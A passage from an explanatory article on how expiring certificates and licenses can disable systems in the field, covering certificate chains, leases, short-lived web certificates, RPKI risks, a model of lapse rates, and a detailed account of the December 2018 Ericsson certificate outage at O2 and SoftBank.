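# Expiring certificates and license checks as a way to disable systems in the field

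## What certificates and licenses do, and what happens when they expire

A digital certificate is a small file that ties a cryptographic key to a name or to a piece of software. It carries a start date, an end date and its issuer's signature. A software license, in the technical sense, is a file or message that lets a program run, usually for a limited time. Web servers, phones, factory controllers and mobile networks depend on large numbers of both, and some of these systems stop when a certificate or license expires before anyone replaces it. In December 2018, mobile-phone users in several countries lost service when a certificate in Ericsson's network software expired.

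A credential is any certificate, key or license file that a system must hold before it will run or before other systems will accept it. The issuer signs credentials and can grant or refuse their renewal. A credential's lifetime runs from its issue to its expiry, and a lapse is the moment a system is left without a valid credential, whether by accident or design. A fielded system is one that the maker has delivered and that is in use elsewhere. An issuer may be able to stop a fielded system without contacting it, by refusing to renew its credential, because the credential already contains its expiry date.

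### Signatures, chains and end dates

Certificates rely on public-key signatures. A signer generates a pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. To sign a file, the signer computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then check that the matching private key produced that signature for that exact file. If even one letter of the file has changed, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key, provided the algorithm is sound and the key is long enough.

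A phone that receives a public key from a stranger can check the stranger's signatures, but it cannot verify whose key it has. A certificate identifies the owner. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the internet's standard format, in which a certification authority signs a statement that binds a public key to its owner, which may be a person or a machine. The signed statement includes the certificate's validity dates, so only the authority can extend them. The receiving machine can check both the signature and the dates without contacting the authority.

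A machine starts out with the public keys of a few authorities, its trust anchors, usually in root certificates that the maker installed. A root authority signs a certificate for an intermediate authority, which signs one for the device. To check the device's certificate, a program follows this chain back to a root it already trusts, and every certificate along the way must be within its validity dates. An expired intermediate certificate can therefore make the check fail for all the device certificates beneath it, however recent they are.

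Different companies may control different links in a chain of trust. Secure Boot, for example, lets a PC start only approved software. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the hardware maker typically owns the top key. Microsoft and others hold keys at the next level, and any of them can change the lists of allowed and blocked software.

Issuers put end dates on certificates mainly to limit how long each key is in use. Venafi's *Understanding time stamping in code signing* explains that the longer a publisher uses one signing key, the more time attackers have to steal it or find it by brute force. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) gives much the same reason for retiring Secure Boot certificates after 15 years. End dates also limit how long an issuer has to keep track of whether a certificate has been revoked, or cancelled early.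 Cooper defines the validity period as the time during which the issuer undertakes to track the certificate's status.

The issuer still chooses the end date. For a device certificate meant to last as long as the device, the same standard recommends a date at the very end of the year 9999. An issuer that cannot keep status records for that long must make sure that no valid chain to the certificate remains once the records stop, for instance by letting its own certificates expire. A nominally permanent certificate may therefore still depend on one that expires.

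### Connections, software and paid functions

Certificates are most familiar as a way to prove identity on a connection. A bank's server presents its certificate, and the customer's browser checks it before sending anything private. Machines also use certificates to identify themselves to each other, often with each side checking the other's. In this use, expiry is meant to block the connection. The browser should warn the user and will normally refuse to connect.

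Checking that software is genuine differs from checking a website, because a program may run for years after its publisher signed it. According to *Mac Code Signing at 20*, Apple recognised that the website rule would give every app an expiry date, and adopted a different one. The common remedy is a time stamp, a second signature from a separate service that records when the publisher signed. The certificate issuer DigiCert explains that if a program has a time stamp, the operating system compares the certificate's dates with the day of signing. Otherwise it compares them with today's date, and may block a program that has worked for years. By default, Windows accepts time-stamped signatures even after the time-stamping service's own certificate expires, though Microsoft's *Code Signing FAQ* notes that publishers and administrators can choose a stricter rule.

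Licenses unlock functions that a customer has paid for. In the simplest arrangement, the supplier sends a license file, which the program reads when it starts. Larger customers often run a license server, a computer that grants permission to programs elsewhere on the network. Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher License Administration Guide* covers a widely used system that supports both methods. A single server is a weak point, so some customers spread their licenses over several. Autodesk's *Licensing Glossary* describes an arrangement in which each server has its own license file and a fixed number of licenses, and the others keep working if one fails.

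Many license servers require periodic check-ins, including Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS), which activates Windows across an organisation. Microsoft states that an activation lasts 180 days and that each computer tries to renew it every seven days. Each successful renewal resets the period to 180 days, which Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation* calls a sliding window. If 180 days pass without a renewal, older Microsoft documentation gives the computer a 30-day grace period, meaning time in which a system keeps working after its credential has expired. The computer then enters "notification mode", in which Windows keeps running but displays reminders. A computer that loses its license server would therefore have 210 days, about seven months, from its last successful renewal before the reminders start.

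Organisations normally run this Microsoft server themselves, so their own staff grant day-to-day permission. If the supplier runs the server instead, it can refuse permission at each weekly check-in.

### One expiry check, step by step

Suppose a factory sensor connects to a server using OpenSSL, an open-source library that many programs use for secure connections. The server sends its certificate, and software on the sensor checks it. An expired certificate can therefore make a working server useless, because the machines that should connect to it reject its certificate.

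The library first builds the chain from the server's certificate to a trust anchor. OpenSSL's documentation describes what comes next. The library checks that each certificate is well formed, that the certificate suits the purpose (one meant for signing software will not necessarily do for a connection), and that the sensor trusts the root for that use. Only then does it turn to the dates. It reads the sensor's own system clock and compares that time with two fields in every certificate of the chain, the root included:

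notBefore ≤ current time ≤ notAfter

In the newest version of OpenSSL, a function described in *X509_check_certificate_times* checks whether the time falls inside the certificate's validity window. It returns 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, along with an error code for "not yet valid" or "has expired". At this level, an expired date has no effect beyond these values.

The application determines what happens when a certificate check fails, and a programmer may have set that behaviour in one line of code years before the certificate expires. According to the manual for the OpenBSD operating system's certificate library, an application can supply a small function that the library calls whenever a check fails. If the function returns 0, verification stops and, in the usual configuration, the connection ends with an alert to the other side. If it returns 1, verification continues as though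 nothing were wrong. Engineers say that a system fails closed if it stops working when a check fails, and fails open if it keeps working.

Certificate checks also depend on the clock. A user of OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, reported that small devices whose clocks reset on reboot rejected good certificates as not yet valid. An owner can also make an expired certificate pass by setting the clock back. When two machines connect, however, the one checking the certificate uses its own clock, so an owner who controls only the machine with the expired certificate gains nothing by changing its time.

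### Stopping, limiting, or changing nothing

The effects of expiry vary widely, even among certificates from one issuer. Apple's *Certificates* lists the consequences for each type it issues. When the certificate behind a company's in-house iPhone apps expires, employees can no longer run those apps, and the company must distribute a new version. When the certificate for a Wallet pass, such as a boarding card, expires, passes already on people's phones keep working, but the company cannot sign new ones or update the old ones. When a developer's certificate for signing Mac applications distributed outside Apple's store expires, people can still install and run the versions already signed.

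Secure Boot is the largest recent example of certificate expiry having a limited effect. Its 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the replacements still starts normally and receives ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer receive new protections for the earliest stage of start-up. The owner sees no difference on the day, but the machine becomes less safe as attackers find flaws that can no longer be patched on it.

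Some software ignores a certificate's expiry date altogether. *Allow certificate time checks to be disabled* (Dukhovni, 2015) quotes a message in which David Woodhouse noted that the Linux kernel deliberately ignores dates when it checks signed modules, the pieces of code that it loads while running. Dukhovni explained that for signed code and signed email, the certificate needs to have been valid when the signature was made.

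What happens when a certificate or license expires depends on which program checks the expiry date, how often it checks, and whether it fails open or closed. If the check runs only at installation, existing machines are unaffected, but a check at every launch can stop them all.

### Refused renewal and hidden dependence

In remote disablement by refused renewal, an issuer deliberately lets a credential expire so that a fielded system stops or loses some function. The issuer doesn't have to send the system anything, as it would with a shutdown command.

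Expiry disables a system only if the system fails closed, the owner has no other source of valid credentials, and the owner cannot get around the check. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because OpenSSL has one option to check against a time other than the present and another to skip the date check. An owner who can change the software can use either option. But an owner cannot install changed software on a machine that accepts only software signed by the supplier, so code signing and expiry reinforce each other.

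Replacing a credential can also be harder than issuing one. To replace a hard-coded certificate, one built into the software itself, the owner needs a new version of the software and a way to install it. Some PCs need new firmware from the hardware maker before they can take the 2023 Secure Boot certificates properly, and Microsoft warns that such updates may exist only for models still within their support period. A PC can therefore miss its renewal because the maker has stopped supporting it, even if nobody meant to disable it.

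Until a certificate or license expires, a machine that will stop on that date behaves exactly like one that ignores it, so years of reliable service don't show which kind it is. Changes in other software can also make a product depend on an expiry date after it has shipped. MacRumors' *Expiring Developer Certificates Causing Some Mac Apps to Refuse to Launch* (2017) recounts that the expiry of a developer's certificate once had no effect on Mac software already shipped. Then Apple began to require a provisioning profile, a signed file that grants an app certain permissions and that became invalid along with the developer's certificate. Several apps failed to launch one weekend in February 2017. macOS still checks these profiles at every launch, according to Apple's *Developer ID certificates*, but those generated after 22 February 2017 last 18 years, regardless of when the developer's certificate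 expires.

Documentation does not always make clear what happens when a certificate expires. According to Apple's *Certificates* page, an installer package with a trusted time stamp still works after its certificate expires, but Apple's *Developer ID certificates* page requires developers to sign such packages again. When a developer asked about this on Apple's forum, in *Expired Developer ID Installer and application certificates*, an Apple engineer gave a reassuring answer and then added, "my advice is that you not trust me here!" He recommended testing on a Mac with its clock set past the expiry date. That is good advice for any owner, but it exposes only the checks that run on that Mac. A remote server with its own clock and rules would need a separate test.

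Several kinds of evidence bear on how much power this gives an issuer. A theoretical model can show when, under its assumptions, withholding renewal would work better than sending an order. Accidental outages show how far a lapse spreads and how long repair takes, although the issuer wanted the system restored. Deliberate refusals show what suppliers and governments have been willing to do and how customers responded. Military documents can establish that particular weapons depend on expiring keys, but they usually don't reveal what happens when the keys expire. Court records contain sworn statements, from parties with a stake in the answer, on whether an AI supplier can disable a model after delivery. Designs for AI processors show what engineers think they could build, which may not be close to anything in use.

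## Why refusing renewal differs from sending a shutdown command

A shutdown command works only if it reaches the machine, whereas an expiry date is already stored on it. Two computer scientists at Stanford set out the theory behind this difference in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files up to date on an office network.

### Leases

Workstations on such a network read their files from a central server and kept local copies to save time. When somebody changed a file on the server, local copies of that file went out of date. The server could command every workstation to discard its copy before each change, but a workstation that had crashed or lost its connection would not answer, and the server could not determine whether it was still using the old version.

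In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) put a time limit on permission to use a copy of a file. A workstation that fetches a file also receives a lease, which is a promise that nobody will change the file without that workstation's approval for a set period, such as ten seconds. During that period, the workstation can reuse its copy without contacting the server. Afterwards, it must ask for an extension. When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If one doesn't reply, the server grants no new leases and waits for the old one to expire. It can then make the change safely, because the silent workstation will no longer use its copy without contacting the server.

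An issuer that refuses renewal can conclude that a distant machine has stopped once the end date has passed, provided that the machine fails closed and its clock is right. Gray and Cheriton described this kind of reasoning as drawing conclusions after time has passed, possibly without any communication.

One variant in the paper closely resembles refused renewal. Nearly every workstation uses certain system files that rarely change, so the server extends all the leases on them with one periodic broadcast. To change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the leases to expire. It needn't contact the workstations or even keep a list of them. This adds little delay, because with so many workstations there is a good chance that one is unreachable, in which case the server would have to wait anyway.

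The Andrew file system, a rival design, relied instead on notices to tell workstations that a file was changing. If a notice failed to get through, the server made the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using the old file until it next contacted the server. Workstations checked in every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. A shutdown command has the same weakness, because a machine that misses it keeps running.

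Short leases added little to server load in a model that Gray and Cheriton fitted to measurements from one workstation. A ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what constant checking required, and the server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. But those machines shared a reliable local network and could renew at any time, which may not be true of equipment in the field.

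### Why an attacker can block a revocation but not an end date

Revocation is the certificate counterpart of a shutdown command. An issuer that learns of a stolen key adds the certificate to a signed list of cancelled certificates or reports the cancellation through an online status service. Either way, the program checking the certificate needs up-to-date information from the issuer.

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest objected that an ordinary certificate guarantees very little, because it may be revoked before its end date. He preferred a certificate that is "good until the expiration date. Period." The checker then never has to look for revocations, and the holder has to supply recent enough proof. Rivest's example was an electronic badge reader at the door of a sensitive room, which might require proof of employment no more than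 a day old. Someone fired last week can't produce that proof, so the reader doesn't need to be notified of the firing.

Rivest also argued that the checker should decide how recent the proof must be, because the checker bears the risk of a mistake. This doesn't apply to equipment that a supplier wants to be able to stop, because the checking program runs on the customer's own machine and the customer would be happy to accept a ten-year-old credential. The supplier therefore has to set the rule in software that the customer cannot change.

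Revoking a web certificate works only if browsers reject certificates they can't check. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, explains that most browsers failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the service that reports its status. They had a decent reason to do this. A traveller at an airport may have to pay for internet access before connecting, and until then the browser can't reach the status service, so it has to accept the payment page's certificate unchecked. An attacker who controls the network can exploit this by blocking status requests so that the browser accepts a revoked certificate. If browsers had failed closed instead, one broken status service would have taken down every site that depended on it.

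When a certificate expires, there is no message for an attacker to intercept, because the browser checks the certificate's end date against its own clock. Topalovic and colleagues therefore proposed certificates that last four days, with each website fetching a new one daily. The issuer revokes a certificate by no longer renewing it. Their working version for a common web server needed no changes to browsers, though users could still click past the expiry warning.

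The two methods can overlap. A website can attach a recent status report, signed on the issuer's behalf, to its certificate. Markham (2014), in *Short-lived certs*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list, pointed out that an attacker who captures a status report valid for three days can misuse a one-year certificate for about as long as a three-day certificate with no revocation. The report is in effect a second credential that expires, so if the checker requires one, the issuer can stop the machine by withholding it. The important difference between the methods is that a machine that receives nothing from the issuer keeps running under a command system but stops under an expiring credential.

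### Shorter lifetimes on the web

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of public web server certificates from 398 days to 47. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour and five abstained, and that all four voting browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. The maximum falls to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029, according to UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025). Hicks confirms in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the first step is now in force.

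Certificate lifetimes had been falling for years. The CA/Browser Forum's first rules allowed 60 months, later cut to 39, and its *Latest Baseline Requirements* dates the 825-day limit to March 2018. The 2025 ballot drew the same contrast as Topalovic and colleagues, describing status services as unreliable and the enforcement of end dates as "incredibly reliable". Issuers must revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, but the ballot acknowledged that this does not consistently happen.

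Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, made certificates lasting 160 hours generally available in January 2026. McPherrin (2026) says in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that they remain optional because not every customer has automated its renewals. Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. Ristić says in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that certificates lasting up to seven days can now omit revocation information. If they do, the issuer's main way to cancel them is to let them expire.

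A check that fails too often gives users a reason to remove it. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* quotes TWCA, one of the issuers that abstained from the vote on shorter certificate lifetimes. TWCA called the step from 100 to 47 days "too drastic" and warned that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections entirely.

None of this shows that issuers wanted more power over websites. The ballot's arguments concern stolen keys and outdated information. A website that one issuer refuses can normally go to another, but equipment that trusts only its maker's root certificate has no alternative. Still, the web's experience is good evidence that automated renewal every few days is practical for well-connected machines.

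### Who must act, what jamming does, and how fast each method works

For a command to work, somebody has to send it, a network has to carry it, and software on the machine has to execute it. A refusal needs only the issuer and a check that the maker built into the machine before delivery. How renewal works determines whether the issuer has to act to refuse. If an employee signs each credential by hand, a strike or a bankruptcy has the same effect as a decision to refuse. If renewal is automatic, somebody has to stop it for that customer. In the design by Topalovic and colleagues, the issuer deletes the site's certificate from its store, and the next renewal request fails.

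Signing credentials in advance weakens the issuer's control. The same design lets an issuer sign a batch of certificates, each with its own validity dates, and leave other companies to distribute them. An owner who obtained a year's batch would not need the issuer's consent again for a year.

Jamming, radio interference that drowns out a signal, blocks a shutdown command for as long as it lasts. It can't prevent expiry, and it can cause it, because a unit that can't receive its renewal stops on the same day as one whose renewal the issuer refused. An enemy can therefore also disable a unit by jamming its renewals until its credential expires.

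A shutdown command can stop a machine with a working connection in seconds, whereas refusing renewal takes effect only when the current credential expires. A unit that renewed just before the issuer's decision can keep running for the credential's full lifetime. If units renewed on different days, a large force would shut down gradually.

An issuer can use both methods, sending a command to disable the machines that receive it and relying on expiry to disable the rest by a set time. Gray and Cheriton's server asked for approval first and let the lease expire if no answer came. Topalovic and colleagues likewise recommended combining four-day certificates with the list of revoked certificates that Google's Chrome browser receives through software updates.

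### Hidden refusals and slow recovery in internet routing

The best analysis of how an issuer might abuse such a system concerns internet routing. The internet consists of separately run networks, each announcing the blocks of addresses it can deliver to. False announcements can divert other people's traffic, so engineers created the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which uses signed authorisations to specify which network may announce which block. Regional registries certify large providers, which certify their customers.

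*On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examines what would happen if RPKI authorities were faulty, hacked or under government pressure. It compares the system to leases and subleases in which the landlord can evict a tenant unilaterally. The address holder has little recourse, because only authorities higher up the same chain can certify those addresses. The chain may also cross borders. In the paper's data, the North American registry could invalidate authorisations for networks in Europe and the Middle East through its certificate for the American provider Sprint.

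Formal revocation in this system appears on a signed public list, where the victim and everyone else can see it. But an authority can also delete or overwrite an authorisation in its own online directory, which adds nothing to the list and which observers would struggle to tell from routine housekeeping. Overwriting can also be more precise than revocation. In one worked example, Sprint could revoke a customer's certificate, but this would destroy five authorisations at once and might cause an outcry. If Sprint instead replaced the certificate with one covering a slightly smaller range of addresses, it would invalidate only the authorisation it wanted to remove.

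Cooper and colleagues list delayed renewal, "accidentally or maliciously", among the causes of missing authorisations. If a route's authorisation is missing but a broader one covers the same addresses, routers classify the route as invalid rather than merely unverified. Some networks might then drop the route, which would cut off those addresses, while others might keep using it as a last resort and stay exposed to certain false announcements.

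The same ambiguity would help any issuer that refuses renewal. A shutdown command leaves a message that investigators can find, whereas a refusal may look like a forgotten deadline or a broken server. The owner does have some advantages, because anyone can read the end date in the credential, and a unit that tries to renew early will detect failed attempts before it stops. With four-day certificates and daily renewal, the owner gets about three days' warning that something is wrong, but can't tell from the failures whether they are deliberate. *From the Consent of the Routed*, a follow-up paper by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, presented tools that detect and display changes in the routing system, so that outsiders could at least notice suspicious ones.

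A refusal to renew is easy to reverse until the credential expires, because the issuer can still renew it and the machine will have lost nothing. After that, the new credential has to reach a machine that may no longer be able to connect. Cooper and colleagues found a similar circular dependency in routing. A provider may keep its authorisations on a server whose own address depends on one of them. If another network receives a damaged copy of that authorisation, it may treat the route to the server as invalid and drop it. That network then cannot fetch the corrected copy, even after the provider has repaired the fault, until somebody intervenes by hand.

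They called this chain of events unlikely but plausible. They based their analysis on technical standards and a model of full deployment, when the real system held less than 1% of the expected authorisations. The same loop could occur outside routing, in any machine that needs a valid credential to reach the server that renews it. A shutdown command can be just as hard to undo if it also disables the radio.

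### What accidental lapses cost the user

An expiring credential will sometimes stop a machine that the issuer wanted to keep running. To estimate roughly how often, suppose that a unit contacts its issuer at random moments, on average *r* times a day, and that each contact renews its credential for a full *L* days. The credential lapses whenever the gap between two contacts is longer than *L* days.

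If contacts are independent and their average rate stays constant (a Poisson process, which is also what Gray and Cheriton assumed for file use), the chance that a given gap exceeds *L* days is e^(−rL). A year contains 365·r gaps on average, so the expected number of accidental lapses per unit per year is

365 · r · e^(−rL)

Each lapse lasts until the next contact, which takes 1/r days on average. Multiplying this average length by the frequency of lapses gives the fraction of time the unit spends without a valid credential, e^(−rL).

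| Contacts per day (r) | Lifetime in days (L) | Lapses per unit per year | Share of time without a valid credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.09% |
| 0.2 | 7 | 18 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.25% |

A unit that averages one contact a day and holds a seven-day credential lapses about once in three years, for about a day. An owner of 1,000 such units would see nearly one lapse a day. If jamming blocks four contacts out of five, each unit lapses about 18 times a year, 54 times as often as before, and is out of action for a quarter of the time.

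A 30-day credential brings the number back down to 0.18 even under jamming, but a unit whose renewal the issuer refuses can then keep running for up to 30 days instead of seven. Under the formula, holding accidents to one per unit per decade requires a credential lifetime of about eight days with daily contact and about 33 days with contact every five days. An issuer that wants both few accidents and refusals that take effect quickly therefore needs good communications, which the enemy will be attacking in a war.

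The model leaves out a lot, mostly in ways that make it too optimistic. The biggest problem is that it treats units as independent. Jamming across a whole region cuts off every unit there at once, and if it outlasts the credential's lifetime, they all lapse, however good contact was before. An equally long failure at the issuer does the same to units everywhere. Topalovic and colleagues recognised that attackers could bring down websites this way, by flooding an issuer with traffic for several days while its customers' certificates ran out. The average number of lapses may be small even if every unit stops in the same week, so it is a poor measure of this risk.

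Contacts also tend to come in bunches. Gray and Cheriton noticed that real file use was burstier than their model assumed, which favoured short leases because one renewal could serve a whole burst of reads. For a unit in the field, bunching makes lapses more likely. If contacts average one a day but arrive in tight groups of five, the unit gets only one useful renewal every five days on average. With a seven-day credential, it then lapses 18 times a year instead of once in three years. A unit that reliably calls in every day never lapses on the same credential.

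Designers can soften the trade-off. A grace period works like a longer lifetime, including the added delay before a deliberate refusal takes effect. Rivest suggested putting two dates in a certificate. It is definitely good until the first, and nobody should accept it after the second. Between the two, a checker could accept it when little is at stake. Equipment could similarly lose its most dangerous functions first. *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update* (Naor and Nissim, 1998) describes a scheme in which one common message updates all certificates. A unit might then get its renewal from any neighbour that had received the message, so a jammer would have to block every such path.

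### Dependence on the clock

All of this depends on the machine's clock being accurate. Gray and Cheriton worked out which clock errors matter. If the workstation's clock runs slow, or the server's runs fast, the workstation may keep using a lease that has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors are harmless to the server and only make the workstation renew sooner than necessary.

If the issuer refuses renewal, equipment in the field with a slow clock can keep running after its credential expires, while equipment with a fast clock stops early. Small clock errors hardly matter when credentials last a month, but they matter more as lifetimes shrink. Topalovic and colleagues warned that a computer whose clock is off by a week might reject a valid four-day certificate.

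If a machine takes the time from an outside signal, anyone who can send or fake that signal can also make its credential expire early by setting the date forward, without jamming any renewals. A machine that relies on its own clock avoids this risk, but the clock drifts. Gray and Cheriton noted that a lease can state a duration instead of a date, so the two sides need not agree on the time and the machine only has to count seconds at roughly the right speed. The issuer then has to trust that nobody can stop or restart the count.

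## The Ericsson failure of December 2018

Accidental lapses do the most damage when many machines share an expiry date, because the machines all stop at once and none is left to take over. At 04:30 UK time on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators. O2, a British operator owned by Telefónica, lost data service across its network for almost 23 hours. SoftBank, in Japan, lost its 4G network for nearly four and a half hours.

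*O2 network outage* (2019), by the UK telecoms regulator Ofcom, explains its investigation of the British failure. The Japanese documents give more detail on how the expiry stopped the equipment. They include SoftBank's slides for a government committee and 総務省's *平成30年度電気通信事故に関する検証報告*, the Japanese communications ministry's review of telecoms accidents in fiscal 2018.

### What the SGSN-MME does

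In a mobile network, base stations exchange radio signals with phones, while a core network identifies subscribers and connects them to the internet. The software that failed, the SGSN-MME, runs in the core. The MME, or Mobility Management Entity, serves 4G phones. The SGSN, or Serving GPRS Support Node, does the equivalent job for 2G and 3G data.

When somebody turns on a 4G phone, it sends a request through a nearby base station to the MME. The MME checks the subscription against a database, records roughly where the phone is, and instructs other equipment to set up a path for the phone's data. It also keeps track of the phone as it moves. Without an MME, the phone still picks up a radio signal but cannot join the 4G network. An operator that loses all its MMEs loses 4G data service everywhere, even if every base station still works.

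O2 lost 2G, 3G and 4G data together. SoftBank's 3G network had separate switches, which kept running, but the 4G failure also stopped voice calls on 4G. Phones then moved to the 3G network and overloaded it.

### How the expired certificate stopped the switches

The certificate was used to monitor the switches, not to admit phones. According to SoftBank, each switch had a health monitor that checked several things, including the switch's workload and access to user records. The monitor needed an encrypted connection, which required a valid certificate. When the certificate expired, the monitor could no longer take readings, so the switch registered a system fault and restarted. Restarting couldn't fix the problem because the certificate was still out of date.

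The switch therefore failed closed indirectly. One engineer gave the certificate an end date, and another made the switch restart whenever its monitor failed. Together, these choices were enough to stop a mobile network on the day the certificate expired, even if nobody had decided that it should stop.

SoftBank may not have needed the certificate. The previous version of its software had run for about ten months without one. When the ministry's accident panel asked what the certificate was for, SoftBank replied that it came with an extra function that another party had requested, according to the panel's minutes, 総務省's *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回） 議事要旨* (2019). One panel member pointed out that no outside certification authority had issued the certificate, so it didn't need a short lifetime. The member suspected that the engineer who created it simply hadn't thought about the date. An expiry date at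 the end of 9999, which the internet standard recommends for long-lived devices, would have prevented the failure.

SoftBank ran the old and new versions of the software side by side from 14 March to 26 April 2018 while it converted its switches one after another. This would have limited the damage from a fault that appeared quickly, but the certificate did not expire until more than seven months after the conversion finished. SoftBank also had centres in Tokyo and Osaka that could take over from each other, but both failed because they ran the same software.

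### The course of the day

The certificate expired at the same instant worldwide, which was 13:30 in Japan.

| UK time | Japan time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 04:30 | 13:30 | The certificate expires and O2's data services fail |
| 04:39 | 13:39 | SoftBank detects the failure of its 4G switches |
| 04:50 | 13:50 | O2 calls in its major incident team |
| 06:54 | 15:54 | SoftBank traces the fault to the switches |
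| 07:22 | 16:22 | SoftBank starts to reload older software |
| 09:04 | 18:04 | SoftBank's service is back across Japan |
| about 16:30 | about 01:30, 7 December | O2 has a fix that works |
| 21:30 | 06:30, 7 December | O2's 2G and 3G data are back |
| 03:12, 7 December | 12:12, 7 December | O2's 4G is fully back |

SoftBank's engineers at first wrongly suspected the transmission links, partly because both centres shared them and partly because staff had carried out other work that day. Alarms were arriving from base stations and other equipment all over the country, and the switches stored their activity logs on board, so nobody could read them once the switches had failed. The engineers isolated transmission equipment until 15:04, to no effect.

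SoftBank then restored service before it had confirmed the cause. One of its representatives described the recovery in 総務省's *ＩＰネットワーク設備委員会（第45回）議事概要* (2019), the minutes of a ministry committee on network equipment. Ericsson told SoftBank that operators abroad had the same problem, and it later emerged that only those with the same version of the software were affected. SoftBank concluded that a different version would probably work, so it took one of several earlier versions it had kept on a backup server and loaded it onto every switch.

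SoftBank had been back in service for more than seven hours by the time O2 had a working fix. Ofcom says O2 needed 12 hours because the cause was unusual, but its decision does not describe the fix. One member of the Japanese committee had heard that other operators, which he didn't name, had no older software version to return to. That would explain why O2 took longer than SoftBank, but no public document confirms it.

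O2's outage was only about half over when the fix was found. The operator needed five more hours to restore 2G and 3G data, and almost eleven to finish restoring 4G. It restored service in stages because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again, and some calls and texts failed in the meantime. Simple estimates of downtime, like the one in the previous section, can be many hours too short for a large network because they leave out the time between fixing the credential problem and resuming work.

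### Why the counts differ

Ofcom counted 25 million direct O2 customers and noted that the failure also affected other connections on the network. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* gives a higher British total, around 32 million, because it includes customers of giffgaff, Sky Mobile and other companies that resell O2's service.

The Japanese ministry reported about 30.6 million affected SoftBank lines. Some official documents call these "users", although a person with a phone and a home router may have two lines. The ministry listed a further 100,000 lines for LINE Mobile, a reseller. Britain and Japan together therefore had between 56 and 63 million affected connections, depending on whether the total includes resellers.

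The number of countries is much less certain. The figure of 11 comes from SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), which says Ericsson told the company of simultaneous failures at other operators "across 11 countries". That could include Japan or exclude it, and TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks* gives both versions. Ericsson declined to give TelecomTV a number, and its own statement mentioned only "a limited number of customers in multiple countries".

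The failure also affected people who may not have realized they depended on a mobile network. Angus Council in Scotland reported that the parking meters in its off-street car parks had stopped working. In Japan, some shoppers couldn't pay by QR code, and delivery companies that used SoftBank phones had trouble running their services. Emergency calls could still get through on SoftBank's 3G network, with some delay, according to the chair of the ministry's committee.

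### What the regulators decided

British law requires operators to take "all appropriate steps" to keep their networks available, and those that fail to do so can be fined. Three, another British operator, paid a fine of £1.89 million in 2017 over a network problem, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Probe O2 UK Over December 2018 Network Outage* (2019). Ofcom confirmed in February 2019 that it was investigating O2, and closed the investigation that November without finding a breach.

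Ofcom found that the certificate was hard-coded into Ericsson's software, and that nobody had told O2 about it or warned that it could stop the software. O2's contract with Ericsson provided for acceptance tests, the checks a customer runs before putting new software into service. Ofcom thought these tests were robust, but they weren't designed to find this kind of mistake in a supplier's development process. Ofcom concluded that it would not have been technically or commercially feasible for O2 to do more beforehand.

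Ofcom's conclusion looks generous given what SoftBank did next. By 10 December, four days after the failure, SoftBank had made it a rule to test new software in the laboratory with the date set in the future. An operator that suspects a hidden end date can run this test without much difficulty. The conclusion is easier to defend as a judgement about what an operator had reason to suspect in 2018, and Ofcom did say that, with hindsight, O2 and others had something to learn.

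Ofcom now expects operators to seek assurances that their suppliers have a policy for managing certificates, monitor whether developers follow it in critical software, document any exceptions and test the result. Ofcom also started asking operators how they handle expiry dates, and it repeated that an operator remains responsible for its network when it buys equipment or services from others.

The Japanese ministry first reprimanded SoftBank formally in a letter of 23 January 2019, 総務省's *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について（指導）* (2019). It noted that this was the company's third serious accident of 2018, and told SoftBank to improve coordination with suppliers and announcements to customers, share the details with other operators, and report back by the end of March. An emergency inspection of Japan's three mobile operators then found that they tested new software in careful stages, but that the risk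 from certificates they couldn't see needed urgent attention.

On 18 July 2019, the ministry revised its recommended safety and reliability standards for the industry. For important software, such as the programs that control switches, the new text recommends that operators contractually bar suppliers from hard-coding certificates with end dates, so that operators can look up those dates at any time. It also recommends keeping several older versions of the software. Accompanying guidance recommends a test with the date set ahead, for instance to the day when the operator plans to retire the equipment.

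The Japanese approach seems stronger than Ofcom's because, according to the ministry's accident review, only a subcontractor of the equipment maker could view the certificate, not the equipment maker itself or the operator. If that is right, Ericsson might have given O2 a sincere assurance in 2018 and been wrong. Ofcom's demand that suppliers monitor their own development might have led Ericsson to discover the certificate, but an operator that can read the expiry date doesn't have to rely on its supplier to find it.

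### One cause or several

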